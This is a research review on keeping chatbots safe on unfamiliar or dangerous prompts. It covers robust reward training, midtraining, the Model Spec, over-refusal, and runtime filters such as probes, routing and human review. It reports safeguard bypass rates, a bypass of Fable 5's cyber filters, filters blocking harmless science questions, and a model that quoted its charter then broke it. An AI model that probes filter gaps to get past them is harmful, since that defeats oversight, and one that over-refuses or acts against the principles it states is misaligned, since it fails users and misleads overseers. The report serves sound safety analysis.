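The algorithm can reweight only the comparisons in its data, so a kind of prompt missing from the data has a weight of zero at any ρ. Reweighting might still help indirectly if some existing examples share the features that matter for the missing prompts.

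The measured gains are small. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on a general preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench.

| Limit on the shift (ρ) | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on reasoning | Average over four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
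| 1.0 | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

No setting clearly improved safety accuracy. The largest average gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about half a point. At ρ = 1, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst example in the batch, which may simply be mislabeled.

Robust DPO did somewhat better. The share of pairs in which the policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability rose from 61.1% to 64.4% on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and from 69.2% to 70.6% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the first result needed ρ = 0.4 and the second ρ = 0.8, and a developer who doesn't know how prompts will change has no obvious way to choose the right value. These tests measure preferences between prepared answers, so they don't show whether the chatbot would write fewer harmful answers.

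Robust training gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, while the easy-to-hard method gives extra weight to easy examples within each stage. The results don't contradict each other, because the two methods define difficulty differently and the studies used different data. Still, they suggest that hard examples are worth emphasising only if their labels are right.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces total variation with two other distances, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the opponent gives any weight to an example that has no probability in training, so it also excludes missing prompts. The Wasserstein distance measures how much weight the opponent moves between examples and how far, so it allows new examples as long as they are close to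 existing ones.

The Wasserstein version is more promising for missing prompts, provided its measure of closeness is good. For example, a harmful request in Hausa might be close to its English version in meaning but far from it in spelling. However, Xu and colleagues focus on changes in people's preferences rather than unfamiliar prompts. Their robust methods did better than standard DPO when the test reward differed from the training reward. In their theory, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

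### Learning from unlabelled prompts

Developers often have prompts and answers of a new kind but no human judgements of them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method for helping a reward model apply what it learned in one domain, such as English, to another, such as Korean. DIAL uses labelled comparisons from the first domain and unlabelled text from the second.

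DIAL adds two parts to a language model. A reward head learns to score answers from the labelled comparisons. A critic learns to distinguish the two domains' embeddings, and its scores estimate the Wasserstein distance between them. The language model learns to reduce that distance while keeping the embeddings useful for the reward head. If this works, the reward head no longer depends on features that occur in only one domain.

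Wu and Choudhury give a bound to justify this:

$$\text{error on new domain}\;\le\;\text{error on labelled domain}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how quickly the reward can change with its input. The bound is useful only if good answers in the new domain end up near good answers in the old one. Making the two sets of answers look alike overall doesn't guarantee this, because they would also look alike if safe Korean answers lined up with unsafe English ones.

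| Transfer | Ordinary reward model | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Clean text to messy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |

All figures are pair accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter model. The gains from English were largest for Korean and Thai and small or absent for Chinese, where the model was probably already stronger. On several of the language tests, DIAL matched a reward model trained on labelled data in the new language.

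The safety result is the largest, but it provides little evidence about prompt shift because the ten labelled examples and the unlabelled data came from the same dataset. It shows that DIAL can make better use of a small number of labels. Wu and Choudhury's language and internet-text tests are closer to a real change of prompts, but they used Reddit questions instead of dangerous requests.

DIAL could make good use of recorded conversations, which contain far more realistic prompts than people can label. It can't adapt to a kind of prompt that nobody has recorded yet, such as a new type of attack.

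### Teaching principles

A model that understands why a request is dangerous might refuse it even in a form that its training examples didn't cover. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in 2024, applies this idea to models that reason before they answer. It trains the model on reasoning that refers to a written safety policy, so that the model can later recall the relevant rules and apply them to a new prompt. The earlier results from *Teaching Claude Why* support the general idea, since training on examples that included the reasons for good behavior reduced misconduct much more than training on examples that only showed the behavior.

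Another method is alignment midtraining, which teaches the model principles of behaviour before it learns to chat. The developer continues pretraining on articles, stories and other documents that describe how the model should behave. If those documents are about the developer's published rules for its models, researchers call the method model-spec midtraining. The aim is to change the pretraining prior, so that the model defaults to better behaviour when its safety training included no relevant example.

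*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier work. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that model-spec midtraining could shape how a model generalised from later training, but researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning, with no clear gains on more realistic chat and agent tests.

### When later training disagrees

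To find out when midtraining fails, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. It can follow a charter and choose crews by their qualifications and how long they have waited for work, or it can choose the cheapest crews. The team trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents that favoured one of these motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives led to different choices.

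| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed that motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Midtraining worked very well when the later examples did not settle the question. But 164 conflicting examples undid most of its effect on the charter model. The paper gives their total size as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, both less than 0.05% of the midtraining text.

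This result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so they didn't favor either one. All the fine-tuning evidence that could distinguish the motives favored the same one, and it was in the same format as the test. As in the earlier problem of harmful meaning and harmful wording, a few examples settled a question that thousands of others left open.

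Real safety data could easily contain more than 2% conflicting examples. In the unfiltered PKU-SafeRLHF data, most of the preferred answers were unsafe. Cleaning the labels may therefore be necessary for the effects of midtraining to last. The effects of Anthropic's document training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the two stages did not conflict.

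Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. The charter models with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates in conversation, but one usually ignored it when assigning crews.

### Rules without examples

Baines and colleagues also tested the main claimed benefit of midtraining, that a model can learn a rule from a description and follow it without having practised it. The documents included all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Models followed those five reliably, with or without midtraining.

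On the other two clauses, midtraining raised the rate of compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one, so both models still broke the rules about half the time or more. The gains shrank when the team replaced stories that showed an AI following those two clauses with general descriptions, because the stories had been supplying some of the missing examples.

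A second experiment used an invented programming language with unusual rules. After fine-tuning on some of the rules, models followed the others less often than before.

The effect of midtraining on the charter also depended on the type of training that followed. In one model, it raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter and sometimes quoted it, then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Recalling a rule is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow it, which is a concern for deliberative alignment too.

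The study is limited because its tasks were invented, most settings had only one training run, and the chat training was much lighter than a commercial model's. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading companies have better methods. Still, the study's results are a good reason to doubt that describing good behaviour can replace examples of it.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*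 (2026) reports that the revision removes much of the detailed guidance on style and adds guidance on using context.

The Model Spec sets a goal for training and doesn't by itself change any model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully meet the new version and that the company is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. So no result yet shows whether the revision makes models safer on unfamiliar prompts.

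Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations already support the answer. An example on which every principle agrees can't teach a model which one should take priority when they conflict. The experiment with the trading ships supports his criticism somewhat.

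### Refusing harmless prompts

Any method that makes a model refuse more can also make it refuse harmless prompts, an error called over-refusal. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because it has learned to react to the word "kill". Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses in a test such as XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

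Over-refusal matters because harmless prompts that resemble attacks may be far more common than real attacks. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Cutting the harmful response rate from 10% to 5% prevents 50 harmful answers. If the same change raises over-refusal from 1% to 5%, it also causes 800 more wrongful refusals. The change could still be worthwhile if the harmful answers are instructions to make a weapon, but probably not if they are mild insults.

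Adding attacks to training and rewarding refusals is the strategy most likely to increase over-refusal. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) warns that strong refusal training can cause over-refusal, and its method mixes harmless data with successful attacks in each round. In the earlier test of reasoning models, safety training sharply raised refusals of harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

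The reward in self-play can reduce over-refusal or make it worse. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge gives the safest score to a refusal or a safe redirection. If every prompt is harmful, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so training also needs to reward helpfulness. In the injection tasks, GPT-Red's defenders earned their reward only if they completed the user's task. OpenAI tests for over-refusal, but the main results for GPT-5.6 don't include a rate.

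The easy-to-hard method caused little or no increase in over-refusal, at least on XSTest. The rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% in one model, stayed at zero in another and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% in the third. Robust training should reduce over-refusal if the examples with the highest loss include harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, because it gives those examples more weight. If the highest-loss examples are nearly all harmful prompts, robust training could increase over-refusal.

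Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can improve safety as well as helpfulness, because the model learns not to treat alarming words as a sign of harm. But XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe prompts, is also a fixed set of prompts. A model could do well on it and still refuse a nurse's question about a lethal dose if the question is in a language or format that the harmless training examples left out.

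## Can unfamiliar or dangerous prompts be caught while the chatbot is running?

Developers also put safeguards around the chatbot that may stop a harmful answer from reaching the user even when the chatbot fails to refuse. Classifiers check prompts and answers, a router sends sensitive conversations to another model, and people review flagged accounts. When someone finds a new failure, engineers retrain the classifiers.

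### Unfamiliar or dangerous

A developer detects unfamiliar prompts by comparing them with the training data, but has to judge what harm an answer could do to detect dangerous ones. A request for a wedding toast in Twi verse may be harmless even though it's unlike anything in training, whereas a plain English request for a bomb recipe is dangerous even though it closely resembles training prompts.

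Suppose that out of a million prompts, 10,000 are unfamiliar and 100 are dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones are unfamiliar. A perfect detector of unfamiliar prompts would flag 10,000 prompts, of which only 50 would be dangerous, and would miss the other 50 dangerous ones. Real detectors are much worse, as the weak results for the energy score showed.

Measuring unfamiliarity is still useful because it shows where to trust the reward model and the classifiers less, and which prompts people should label next. But a chatbot shouldn't refuse prompts just because they're unfamiliar, since that would mostly turn away speakers of less common languages and people with unusual jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI describe filters that look for danger rather than unfamiliarity.

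### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of the dangerous prompts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Flagged prompts then go to a slower second check, which confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Out of a million prompts | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
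| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 94 | 50 | 65% |

The first classifier wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless prompts, but harmless prompts are so much more common than dangerous ones that about 98% of its flags are wrong. For half of its flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall fiftyfold, to 0.01%.

The second check raises the share of flags that are correct to about two thirds, but it misses five more dangerous prompts. It runs on only 0.5% of traffic, so even if it uses 100 times as much compute per prompt as the first check, it adds only about half of the first check's total compute. The improvement in accuracy assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, so running the same classifier twice would not help.

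### A two-stage filter in practice

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The developer writes rules about allowed and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. In the paper's tests, the system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, and raised the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

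In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt classifier with one that also reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. Reading the two together helps because "double the amount" is harmless in a conversation about cake but may not be in one about medicine. Reading answers should also make the filter less dependent on having seen similar prompts in training, since instructions for making a weapon are often recognisable however strange the request was.

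Their final system works like this:

1. A linear probe reads the hidden states that the chatbot already computes and scores the exchange for harm at each token.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model trained as a classifier reads the exchange too.
3. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

The probe requires almost no computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

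Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. A dangerous exchange usually has a harmless beginning, and ordinary training would push the probe to see danger there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t by:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄_t is the probe's average harm score over the last 16 tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are. If a dangerous exchange scores −2 at an early token and 4 at a later one, the later token gets 99.8% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm.

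The table compares four versions. A serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious bypasses per million attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
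| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. The newest system's bypass figure comes from a single success in about 198,000 queries. If that system were no more secure than the oldest, testers would have expected 3.7 successes on average, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Expert attackers outside the paid testing programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

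In a month of real Claude traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the queries it received. Even so, if one query in 10,000 was dangerous, at most one in five flags was correct.

The errors of the probe and the language-model classifier were also less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed. The best combination beat either of its parts alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, but the researchers chose each pair's weights using those same exchanges, so the comparison somewhat favors the combination.

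### Sending the conversation to another model

A developer can have a different model answer a flagged prompt instead of blocking it. OpenAI does this to get a better answer. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its router sends the parts of conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models, or to GPT-5 Instant when the user has chosen GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason. A false alarm does little harm, since the user still gets a capable model.

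When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could give less help to an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

The filters hindered some users much more than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted safeguard refusals as failures. The filters had blocked about 40% of the questions that Fable 5 would otherwise have answered correctly. These exam questions are harmless, and they are closer to a scientist's work than to ordinary use.

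Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. An agent needs this coverage because dangerous text can arrive in an email from someone else. But a document the user didn't write can also switch the conversation to a weaker model. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the checks again. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything.

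Users also need to know when a switch happens. Anthropic at first moved some Fable 5 requests about building AI models to a weaker model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that it made these switches visible after complaints. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

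Some false alarms are unavoidable if the filter checks only the prompt, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same words. Anthropic therefore also considers who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Attacks are rarer among vetted users, so a flagged virology question from an approved laboratory is much less likely to be one. Vetting doesn't help a student or an independent researcher without approval.

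### Human review

Human reviewers can catch problems that depend on context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts and conversations for trained reviewers, because a classifier may miss intent or nuance. The reviewers read the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and users can appeal bans.

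Human review is slow and expensive. If a filter flagged 0.05% of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages in mid-2025, people would have 9 million flagged messages to read each week. At two minutes each, that would take about 7,500 full-time reviewers. The 0.5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example would require 75,000. People can therefore realistically review only what is left after automated checks have removed nearly all the false alarms.

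The review usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but a ban can limit how often an attacker tries. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each attack, cutting an attacker from 100 tries to five lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 5%. Bans work less well against people who can easily open new accounts, which is why OpenAI also tries to detect those accounts.

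The other drawback is a loss of privacy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system for businesses in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does any human review itself. This keeps Anthropic's staff out of confidential conversations, but the customer's reviewers presumably can't compare a suspicious pattern with what other customers have seen.

### Retraining the filter after a failure

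A developer can retrain a small classifier much faster than a chatbot. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's tests also showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the original failure was probably less serious than the response suggests.

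The repair made the filter flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would handle a new one.

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attack that gets slightly past the filter then reaches mostly harmless material, and only a stronger attack reaches the dangerous material. At launch, the margin for biology covered almost the whole subject.

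Anthropic later rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. If so, roughly 85% of the launch filter's biology flags were for requests that Anthropic now allows.

A classifier's false-alarm rate can fall because the policy on what to block has changed, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic changed both the classifier and the policy for Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per coding session than Fable 5's. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

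### Gaps in the filters' own coverage

Classifiers learn from collected or generated examples, so they have coverage gaps too. The weapons filter above learned from synthetic exchanges about one group of dangers, so there is no reason to expect it to detect a chatbot encouraging a delusion. A filter can also do badly on unfamiliar prompts about the danger it was built for, as the earlier probe for malicious prompts did.

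Prompt shift also affects the false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. On Anthropic's real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target in this case, but one was nearly twice the other. The researchers suggest that automated red-teaming and training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

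A filter helps most when it catches the dangerous prompts that the chatbot misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous prompts independently, only 1% get past both, but if both learned from similar examples and miss the same prompts, 10% still get through. The two stages of a filter have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues trained the first-stage probe and the second-stage classifier on the same kind of data, and an exchange that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier.

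### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which act as filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these classifiers were not yet good enough for stronger models and that the pause had delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage on the pause.

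Anthropic had made the opposite choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked instead of waiting weeks or months for a more precise filter. Blocking a whole subject is tolerable when most customers can do without it. Blocking all of coding would be much harder, because defenders and attackers use the same tools and files, and many of Anthropic's customers do most of their work in coding.
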